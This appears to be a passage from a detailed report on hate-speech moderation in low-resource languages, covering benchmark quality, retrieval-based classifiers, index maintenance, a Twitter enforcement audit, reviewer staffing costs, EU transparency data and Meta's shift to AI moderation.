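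Translation can badly damage a test set. Mustafa and Wu report that having language models and people refine the text cut translation errors in Bengali from 71% to 12% in *LinguaSafe* (2025), a benchmark in 12 languages. *LinguaSafe* also cites earlier research in which translated prompts drew less toxic output from language models than native text did. A benchmark made of translations may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

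Differences in label quality can also distort comparisons between languages. In one set of hate-speech competitions, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English (0.85 against 0.81). But the Bodo annotators had agreed with each other far more often (0.63 against 0.37), and the Bodo posts were easier to classify, so the higher score doesn't show that the technology works better in Bodo.

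Claims about the number of languages covered need checking too. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined about 20 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of broad coverage often did not hold for individual languages. A team should read a sample of the Tamil text before trusting a benchmark that lists Tamil.

The review's scores are approximate. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu independently scored 12 of them. They gave the same score only 51% of the time, though 92% of their scores were within one point of each other. Agreement was among the lowest on native text and dialects (0.21, where 0 is chance). They then made the definitions more precise and revised the scores. The counts of missing features are therefore more useful than small differences in score between benchmarks.

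### Figures to publish for each language

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), which draws lessons from Google's widely used toxicity classifier, recommends testing and reporting every supported language separately. It also points out that the model name in OpenAI's moderation service stays the same when the underlying model changes, so an evaluation has to identify the version tested. Yao and colleagues recommend publishing the share of cases handled automatically at the threshold in use. An evaluation of harmful-content flagging should publish the following for each language.

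| Figure | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date and threshold | The result may not apply to a later model or another threshold |
| Numbers of harmful and harmless test posts, and how the team found them | A keyword sample is unlike ordinary traffic |
| Shares of native, translated and machine-written text | Translations may lack local insults |
| Policy used and annotator agreement | Unclear labels limit the score of any classifier |
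| Estimated prevalence, with a margin of error | Precision depends on it |
| AUC | It shows whether moving the threshold could help |
| Recall and false-positive rate, with margins of error | A low rate of one error can hide a high rate of the other |
| Precision at the estimated prevalence | It shows how many flags would be wrong on the platform |
| Shares of posts flagged, left up and sent to review | A language may depend on reviewers the platform doesn't have |
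| Error rates for dialects, mixed languages and Latin spelling | Formal text can be much easier to classify |
| Functional test results | A random sample contains too little counter-speech to test |

If a language has only three harmful test posts, the evaluation should report that count and mark recall as "not measured". A recall of 100% from three posts would look better than 80% from 300, although only the second is good evidence that the classifier works.

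## Updating the index when words or rules change

Harmful language keeps changing after a platform has trained its classifier. *HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful words over more than a century, cites studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on posts from a different period than their training data. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) warns that an outdated word list misses new slurs and also flags harmless language. Platforms also change their rules. Meta, for example, began treating the Kenyan word "tugeges" as a slur in January 2024.

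When words or rules change, a moderator can in principle update the index by adding a post or correcting a label, without retraining. Whether that works depends on how the system uses the labels.

### What an edit changes

In plain kNN, relabelling an indexed post changes its vote from the next search onwards, but in kNN+ it has no effect until the team retrains the model. *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* presents kNN+'s ability to take in examples with new kinds of label without retraining as an advantage, but this is possible only because the model ignores labels when it classifies a post. If a moderator adds a post containing a new coded insult and labels it "hate", the text can become a neighbour of similar posts, but the model can't use the label to recognise the word as an insult. Deleting a post has an immediate effect because another neighbour takes its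 place.

A language model that receives labelled examples may not follow them. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta that was tested on prompts for image generators. It retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model uses them to classify the prompt. When the researchers swapped every label in the library, the model changed its answer to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. A moderator could therefore easily ban something new by adding examples, but would struggle to lift a ban on anything the model had already learned to treat as unsafe.

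In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave two models, Jev and Laya, the five most similar past decisions for each post. Jev generally became more accurate, while Laya often flagged a different number of posts without getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

| System | Effect of adding an example | Effect of changing a label |
|---|---|---|
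| Plain kNN | Immediate | Immediate |
| kNN+ | Immediate for the text, none for the label | None until retraining |
| Language model with retrieved examples | Immediate, if the model follows the example | Varies, and may work in only one direction |
| Classifier trained on retrieved posts | None until retraining | None until retraining |

A team can also edit the written policy without changing the labels. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested a product from their company, Contextual AI. It retrieves the relevant parts of a policy and has a language model apply them. They added Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of human-like animal characters) to the protected groups, and the system reached an F1 of 0.97 on sentences about them. When they removed one of these groups, the system accepted at least 97% of the sentences about that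 group.

The edits had side effects, though. Removing homeless people from the list cut detection of hate against Trump voters, who were still on it, from 94% to 85%. The sentences were English templates, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real posts. A team should still rerun its functional tests for every group after an edit.

### CaseLaw

Lu and colleagues at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, published CaseLaw in November 2026. They designed it so that moderators can apply a new policy by editing stored cases. It classifies a post in five steps.

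1. A model called NoteCap condenses the post into five fields: original phrases that might break a rule, the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression.
2. An encoder turns these fields into an embedding.
3. The system finds the 16 nearest of 40,000 stored cases.
4. Each of these cases gets a vote only if its similarity to the post reaches that case's own threshold.
5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

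The team set each threshold by weighing missed violations against false alarms on a separate set of posts. Cases that only hint at hostility get higher thresholds, so they count only when a post is very similar to them.

To test a policy change, Lu and colleagues used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. The new policy added four exemptions, such as one for factual statements about an individual that don't generalise to a whole gender. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not their text. The researchers updated the stored cases without changing CaseLaw's models. The table gives percentages averaged over the four levels.

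| Method | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Language model with examples labelled under the old policy | 64.9 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 53.8 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, which is good evidence that relabelling works in a system that votes on labels. Its lead over the other methods is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report whether the researchers also relabelled Class-RAG's library or retrained the fine-tuned model. If they did neither, the comparison mostly shows that old labels don't fit new rules.

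Relabelling also takes a lot of work. If a fifth of the stored cases were affected, as in the whole dataset, 8,000 needed new labels. Experts had already supplied these for the experiment. For a live platform, Lu and colleagues suggest searching for affected cases with typical examples and keywords, then having moderators check the results. They don't measure how many affected cases such a search would miss.

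A small language would have far fewer cases. CaseLaw's macro F1 fell from 83.8 to 64.0 when it had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000. The lowest recall for any label also fell, from 77% to 51%, when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. The English Wikipedia index used for kNN+ has almost nine neutral comments for every flagged one.

None of the tests compared posts in one language with stored cases in another. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, far more than a Tamil team could afford. A general-purpose language model could probably replace NoteCap, since precision on safe posts was 80% with GPT-6.1-sol and 85% with NoteCap. But the team would have to reset the cases' thresholds using Tamil posts, or most of those posts could go to human reviewers.

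### Faster responses to new trends

TikTok uses a similar search to catch harmful video trends, as Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*. Moderators or software choose a few "seed" videos from a new trend, and the system acts on new videos that are similar enough to a seed. In tests on 25 trends, with 5% of each trend's videos as seeds, AUC rose from 0.85 with an ordinary classifier to over 0.99, and the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.35 to 0.955. The classifier's training data included none of these trends, so the results show how much a few fresh examples help.

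On the live platform, adding the search increased the number of moderation actions by 10.32%. TikTok could respond to a new trend within a day, compared with an average of five days for updating a classifier, and the cost of handling trends fell by more than 80%. For three trends, the researchers report that the search found at least 95% of the videos and the classifier under 3%. These recall figures may be too high, because the total may leave out videos that both systems missed. For one trend, the figures correspond to 138 videos for the search and 3 for the classifier, which add up to exactly the total of 141.

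Chen and colleagues report that edits to Class-RAG's library take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining typically takes days to weeks. On an unfamiliar set of prompts, the system's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.23. Adding 1,691 examples, many from the same source as the test prompts, raised it to 0.79. The researchers also averaged the scores for the original prompts and eight altered versions, such as ones with typing errors. This average rose from 0.24 to 0.50 with the first 212 examples and to 0.68 with all of them. (One table gives the last figure as 0.912, but its own rows average 0.68.)

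The large gain from the first 212 examples is somewhat encouraging for a team that has few. However, the Class-RAG tests were all in English, and TikTok trained its encoder on 430 million videos, more than half of them with detailed risk labels. Videos in a trend also tend to resemble one another, whereas people can express the same insult in very different words.

### The Colombian police cartoon

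A wrong entry does more damage when it can decide the outcome alone. In plain kNN with ten neighbours, a mislabelled post supplies one vote in ten. In TikTok's system, one wrong seed can decide the outcome, and in CaseLaw one case does so if no other case reaches its threshold. One entry is also enough in Meta's media-matching banks, which store known images so that software can find copies.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision describes the effect of one such entry. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which officers beat a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to an image bank meant for criminal organisations. In January 2022, 16 months after the post, Meta's software matched the cartoon to the bank and removed it. The post had three views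 and no user reports.

The software also removed other copies. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the image in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of copies removed.

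Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank. In this case, either both reviewers made the same mistake or the check failed, so even with a second review, the bank needs a way to correct entries later.

Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review it again. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of cleared images so that its software doesn't remove them again. Teams remove entries with high appeal rates from some established banks within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks under each policy, arguing that the figures could confuse readers without enough context.

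### A maintenance routine for a small language

A team working in Tamil or Quechua needs a routine that a few native speakers can manage part-time. Moderators, community groups and the people who handle appeals can all propose entries, but nobody should add one directly to the live index. Anyone proposing a word should supply two posts that use it, one harmful and one harmless.

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for lists of slurs in English, French and Greek. Each entry describes the word's harmless meanings as well as its offensive ones. The Greek *adelfi*, for example, means "sister" or "nun" but can also be an insult to gay people. Experts checked all 288 Greek entries but only about a tenth of the 3,904 English ones, so one advantage of a short list is that people can check all of it.

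A second native speaker should then label each proposed post without seeing the first label. Lu and colleagues keep new cases outside the live library and admit a batch only if reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample. Sampling is unreliable for small batches. If a team checked five entries out of 50, reviewers would agree with all five labels about 5% of the time even if true agreement were only 55%. Checking all 50 would cost $5 at the earlier rate of $0.10 a judgement.

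Before approving a batch of new entries, the team should classify the previous week's posts with and without the batch and read every post whose result changes. It should also reject near-duplicates of existing entries. CaseLaw's macro F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.5 when near-duplicates made up three quarters of its library, even though the library was the same size.

Each entry also needs an expiry date. Six months is reasonable for nicknames and coded words, and two years for explicit threats, whose meaning changes little. An expired entry should stop counting until a native speaker renews it. The team therefore needs a list of upcoming expiries so that useful entries don't lapse unnoticed. To see whether the index is becoming outdated, the team can measure accuracy separately for each period, as *Hatevolution* (2025) does by year.

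For every decision, the system should log the version of the index, the neighbours, their similarities and their labels at the time. For kNN+, it should also log the attention weights. With this log, the team can calculate an entry's precision much as TikTok does for its seeds:

precision of an entry = confirmed violations it helped to flag / all reviewed posts it helped to flag

The team won't get 215 appeals in a small language, so it should pause an entry much sooner, for example after three successful appeals out of three. If a fifth of appeals normally succeed, three out of three would succeed by chance less than 1% of the time. After correcting an entry, the team can use the log to find the posts that entry helped to flag, classify them again and reverse any wrongful removals and penalties. Meta reversed the remaining cartoon removals only after the Board had selected the case.

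Appeals won't reveal harmful posts mislabelled as neutral, because few people appeal when a post stays up. Once a month, a native speaker should therefore recheck the neutral entries that appear most often as neighbours.

Coordinated false reports are a further risk when moderators use reports to find seeds, as TikTok's do. A hostile group could mass-report a minority's posts to get them into the index as examples of harm. The team should therefore use reports only to choose posts for review, never to label them, and reviewers shouldn't see how many reports a post received. The team can count a burst of reports from accounts that often act together as a single report, but shouldn't discard it, since mass reports can be genuine, like those of the Maghrebi users mentioned earlier. A hostile group could also flood the platform with appeals to disable a valid entry, so only appeals that a native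 speaker has upheld should count towards pausing it.

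## Ranking posts for human review and auditing a platform

When harmful posts are rare, most of the posts a classifier flags are harmless, so a platform shouldn't delete everything that is flagged. The usual alternative is triage, which ranks posts by score so that human reviewers see the most likely violations first. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the 2026 audit of Twitter, is the most thorough public test of triage.

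### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. They drew 45,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and 45,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Two thirds of these 540,000 tweets were a random sample. For the rest, they favoured tweets that had received likes, replies or shares within ten minutes. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy, and their agreement was moderate (0.50).

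Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. The table covers the random samples of 30,000 tweets per language. Its last column gives the best classifier's average precision. A perfect ranking has an average precision of 1, and a random ranking has one about equal to the share of hateful tweets.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Share hateful | Gone after five months | Average precision |
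|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 23% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 22% | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 16% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 9% | 0.21 |

About 80% of the 706 hateful tweets were still online, and 144 were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the hateful tweets. The other missing tweets had disappeared individually, and the data don't show whether Twitter or the people who posted them deleted them. The differences between languages are small enough to be due to chance.

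Twitter's enforcement was much stronger against scams and adult content than against hate. About 56% of scams and 50% of adult content had disappeared. After allowing for language and a few features of each tweet, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, and that difference could be due to chance. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, though there were only 60 violent ones. The most obvious cases, which all three annotators called hateful, disappeared at about the same rate as tweets that only one annotator called hateful.

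Musk took over about a month into the five-month period. The researchers attribute most of the result to the earlier management, because its moderators stayed for the first month and even the most blatant violent hate stayed up through it. German law at the time required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, with fines of up to €50 million, yet the removal rate was no higher for posts in German. This may be because the authorities had fined platforms only for faulty reporting and procedures.

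### Poor classification, useful ranking

The researchers tested up to five popular open classifiers per language, along with Google's Perspective API, which performed best in all eight languages. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate, but only by flagging a great many harmless tweets.

The rankings were more useful because, on average, half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, the top 3,200 would contain about 145 hateful tweets, or one in every 22 tweets. Deleting all 3,200 would be indefensible, but a reviewer who reads them will find hateful tweets about 16 times as fast as one who reads tweets at random.

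Many of the false alarms near the top were merely offensive tweets, which made up 38% of the top 0.5%. Others quoted or mentioned hate. Searching for explicit phrases doesn't avoid this problem. The researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that openly call for killing members of a protected group and found 90 matches, only five of which were real calls for violence.

### How many reviewers it would take

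The audit then simulated a review queue. The number of posts that reviewers can get through in a day is:

posts reviewed = M × r × h / k

Here M is the number of reviewers, r is the number of posts each reads per hour, h is the hours each works per day, and k is the number of people who read each post. If each reviewer reads 100 posts an hour for eight hours a day, and three people read each post, then each additional reviewer lets the team review 267 more posts a day. The simulation ranks tweets by the classifier's score multiplied by log(1 + e), where e is the engagement (likes, replies and shares) in the first ten minutes. Reviewers start with the highest-ranked tweets and work down.

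The researchers counted 31% of Twitter's reported staffing as working on hate speech. That share would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate in the six languages with published figures, with meaningful reductions for English, French and German users but almost none for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users.

Roughly 1,000 reviewers were enough to reach a high level of protection in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Volume probably explains most of this gap, because there were about nine times as many Arabic tweets as German ones. The Arabic classifier was also worse at ranking tweets. The gap in cost is smaller, because the study assumes reviewers are paid $4.53 an hour for Arabic, based on prices in Egypt, and $15.15 for German. At those rates, ten times as many Arabic reviewers would cost about three times as much.

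The next table converts the study's estimates into approximate dollars a year, using Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | $66 million | $21 million | $401 million |
| The same, with one reader per tweet at twice the speed | $10 million | $3 million | $66 million |
| Have reviewers see 80% of hateful tweets | $417 million | $14 million | $843 million |

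Preventing engagement is usually much cheaper than finding every hateful tweet, because two thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes and 11% of them had 80% of it. (German is an exception that the study doesn't explain.)

These costs are uncertain. The researchers call the staffing figures an upper bound because three people read each tweet, but the wage bill leaves out managers, training and offices. The simulation also assumes that reviewers act immediately, and it uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much engagement the reviewers prevent. A real platform can't prevent engagement that has already happened, and early engagement predicts later engagement only imperfectly.

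### Is money the limit?

The audit concludes that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. The evidence is strongest for English and German. Protecting English users would cost about 1.3% of revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10%. For German users, the cost would be less than half the maximum fine under the law at the time. Twitter also removed scams far more often than hate, which suggests that it could enforce rules it treated as important.

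The conclusion is weaker for the eight languages together. Preventing 80% of engagement costs 7.9% of revenue, above the 6% maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. Much of that cost comes from languages in which the classifiers rank tweets badly, so better classifiers would reduce it considerably. Companies also respond to the fines they expect, so the maximum fine is the wrong benchmark for predicting what they will do. The European Commission issued the first fine under the Act only in December 2025, charging X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

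The study deliberately excluded small languages by choosing widely used ones that already had at least one public hate-speech dataset. In a language without such a dataset, the classifier may not rank hate near the top, and triage then loses its advantage. Shahid and colleagues argue that more data alone would not fix this, because developers design models and text-processing steps around English and neglect languages that have complex word forms or are often mixed with others. Poor technology can itself result from a lack of investment. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, argues that companies have invested too little in both moderators and AI systems in markets they consider marginal.

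### A queue for a small language

Suppose people write 25,000 posts a day in a small language, and 72 of them (0.29%) are hateful. The platform has two reviewers, who each read 100 posts an hour for six hours a day. They could divide their 1,200 daily readings like this.

| Posts | Readings |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked new posts | 800 |
| User reports and appeals | 200 |
| Second readings before a removal | 100 |
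| Random posts from lower in the ranking | 100 |

Having three people read every post, as in the audit, would use up the reviewers' time. Here a second reviewer reads only the posts that the first reviewer wants to remove, which protects legitimate posts but doesn't catch hate that the first reviewer missed. The random posts help measure how much hate the ranking misses.

The value of the 800 readings depends on the classifier. The last two columns below show what it would take to find half of the hateful posts every day for a year, at the earlier rate of $12 an hour.

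| Quality of the ranking | Hateful posts in the top 800 | Reviewers on duty to find half | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the hate is in the top 3.2%, as in the audit | 36 | 2 | $53,000 |
| Half the hate is spread evenly over the top 20% | 6 | 9 | $237,000 |
| Random order | 2 | 22 | $578,000 |

A large company could afford the reviewers for this language even with a useless classifier. This supports the audit's conclusion in a way the audit itself couldn't, but only if the company can find 22 people who read the language and are willing to do the work. A company that wanted to cover hundreds of such languages would have a strong reason to improve the ranking first.

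The audit's ranking formula needs a change before it can work for a small language. If a post has no early engagement, log(1 + e) is 0, so the post ranks at the bottom however hateful it is. These invented posts show the effect, using natural logarithms.

| Post | Classifier score | Early engagement | Audit's formula | Adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a family in a village group | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.87 |
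| Insult against a caste | 0.60 | 20 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| Sarcastic joke about a politician | 0.30 | 200 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The adjusted formula uses log(2 + e) and multiplies the result by three for threats, which moves the threat from last place to first. Choosing the multiplier is a policy decision, and somebody has to identify the threats, for example with a second classifier. Large platforms already consider severity. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), its technology selects posts for review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule.

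If both reviewers finish at four in the afternoon, a threat posted at five won't be reviewed until the next morning. Staggering their shifts would shorten the delay at no extra cost.

A platform without enough native speakers to review posts may have English speakers read translations, or rely on volunteers. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harm in translated posts differently from native speakers. X uses volunteers to write and rate Community Notes on misleading posts, and publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. The gap disappeared when they held the number of ratings per note constant, so the main cause was a shortage of raters. A volunteer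 system for hate speech would probably have the same shortage.

### Judging a platform from outside

An outsider auditing how well a platform serves a language should first check whether it has moderators who can read that language. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used these reports and found that millions of people in the EU post in languages for which smaller platforms, including X, have no moderators. The Media Leader reports from the same research that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many posts in Italian. An outsider should therefore divide the number of moderators for each language by the number of posts in it, and also ask how many of those moderators work on hate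 speech.

For the first half of 2025, Meta published an error rate for Facebook's automated actions on posts in each of the 24 official EU languages, measured as the share of actions it later reversed.

| Language | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

Reversal rates depend on how many users appeal successfully as well as on how often the software is wrong, so they don't show that Facebook's software is four times as accurate in Irish as in Maltese. Meta warns that some reversed decisions were not errors and that some errors are never reversed. Suppose the software removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, 200 of them wrongly. If half of the users affected by those errors appeal successfully in one language and a tenth do in the other, the reversal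 rates are 10% and 2%. The rates also leave out harmful posts that stayed up. Meta's overall rate for Facebook and Instagram, 4.1%, is lower than the rate for any single language, so it must cover a different mix of content.

Appeals give a little more information. EU users filed 197,216 complaints about Facebook removals for hateful conduct, and Facebook restored 22,804 posts, or about 12%. For adult nudity, it restored 55%. Some of the restored posts came from complaints in earlier periods. People also complained 1.9 million times that Facebook had left up posts they reported, and it then removed about 190,000. That last figure is valuable because it counts harmful content the first decision missed, but Meta doesn't break any of these figures down by language.

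An overall median response time can also hide long delays in one language. The median time to decide an appeal was 0.9 hours on Facebook and Instagram combined. If 1% of appeals were in Maltese and each took a month, that median would hardly change. An outsider should ask for the median and 95th-percentile times for each language.

The first transparency reports in a common EU format came out in early 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this data helps civil society and regulators hold platforms accountable. It is less useful for comparing languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had reported the accuracy of their software by country instead of by language. A figure for Estonia, for example, mixes posts in Estonian and Russian. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track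 the language of its content. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, found in earlier reports that Meta included illegal hate speech in a broader category, which makes its record on hate harder to judge.

Platforms also have to submit each moderation decision to a public EU database, so outsiders can compare the database with the platforms' own reports. Facebook's two totals differ by about 7% for actions it took on its own initiative under its own rules. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions for user content, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the database. Neither YouTube figure is a reliable basis for calculating error rates until the company explains the difference.

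Independent appeals are another check, but they depend on platforms' cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content. Without that content, the centre can't review the decision independently.

For Tamil, Swahili or Quechua, which the EU reports leave out, a local group can run a small version of the Twitter audit.

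1. Native speakers collect 200 public posts that clearly break the platform's rule and 200 ordinary posts of about the same age.
2. They report a randomly chosen half of the harmful posts through the platform's own form.
3. They check every post after a day, a week and a month, and record any reply from the platform.

The ordinary posts show how often authors delete their own posts. If 20% of the unreported harmful posts and 12% of the ordinary ones are gone after a month, the platform probably removed about 8% of the harmful ones. With 100 unreported harmful posts, the margin of error on the 20% is about 8 points, so the test can detect neglect but not small differences. The group should also track whether the platform removes posts that quote hate to condemn it.

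### Moderation during conflicts

Moderation failures in a single language have mattered most during violence between groups. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from a network of digital-rights organisations, describes what happened in Myanmar. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled the country after the violence of 2017, and the United Nations later found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in spreading hate against them. The posts were public, and outsiders could find them. In 2018 Reuters found at least 1,000 in Burmese attacking Rohingya or other Muslims. APC blames a lack of investment in people who understood the language and the situation. The army carried out the expulsions, so the posts were not the sole cause.

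Sri Lanka had a similar failure in 2018, when anti-Muslim riots left three people dead. A consultancy that Meta hired found that Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review content in Sinhala, the country's main language. Two people could not have reviewed enough posts during a national emergency, however well the posts were ranked.

BSR, another consultancy that Meta hired, reviewed the company's enforcement during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Its 2022 report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. BSR found unequal effects on users but no intentional bias. One reason for the difference was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta may also have sent Arabic posts to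 reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Giving a language its own classifier can therefore increase wrongful removals, especially if the reviewers can't correct its mistakes.

### Meta's move to automated moderation

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said it would replace some of its outside moderators with AI systems over the next few years, deploying each system only after it had consistently outperformed current methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

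Meta defends the systems partly on quality. It says that in early tests they caught twice as much prohibited adult solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. It also says they can add capacity in any language as needed and keep up with regional code words and slang. If that is true, Tamil and Quechua users could gain the most, because the old arrangement gave them so little. Software would also spare reviewers from looking at graphic content all day.

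However, none of the published results concerns hate speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a measure of global enforcement precision, but precision does not count harmful posts that stay up, and the global figure can be high even when precision in a small language is low.

Meta has already begun cutting staff. Social Media Today reports that Meta listed about 5,900 moderators for the EU in its report on the first half of 2026, down from about 7,700 in March. APC says that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included people who worked on platform safety. APC also cites June reports that Meta planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI, a figure that does not appear in Meta's March statement.

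Critics argue that these cuts will do the most damage where moderation was already weakest. Myanmar and Sri Lanka are good evidence that having too few local reviewers can be dangerous, but they don't show how well the new systems work. The Twitter audit, which bears more directly on that question, found that automated moderation without human review would leave up more hate, remove more legitimate posts, or both. However, it tested only one large language model, GPT-5.1, with a single prompt, and stronger models have come out since. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing precision and recall for hate speech in each language, before and after the change.

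The Oversight Board is now looking into this. When Meta announced its plan, the Board welcomed the possible benefits, including better moderation in low-resource languages. It also warned that language models can be biased, invent things and misread sarcasm or coded language, and it questioned whether they could protect people's rights in a crisis. It called for independent oversight of the transition and for performance data.

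On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). To produce guidance for the whole industry, the Board is asking the public for evidence on how language models compare with existing classifiers and reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders can test the systems. It also specifically asks for research on low-resource languages.

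The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which gives it a better view than any outside researcher has. But if it learns the error rates for Tamil or Swahili, it may not be allowed to publish them. In the Colombian cartoon case, Meta did not let the Board publish the number of posts removed.
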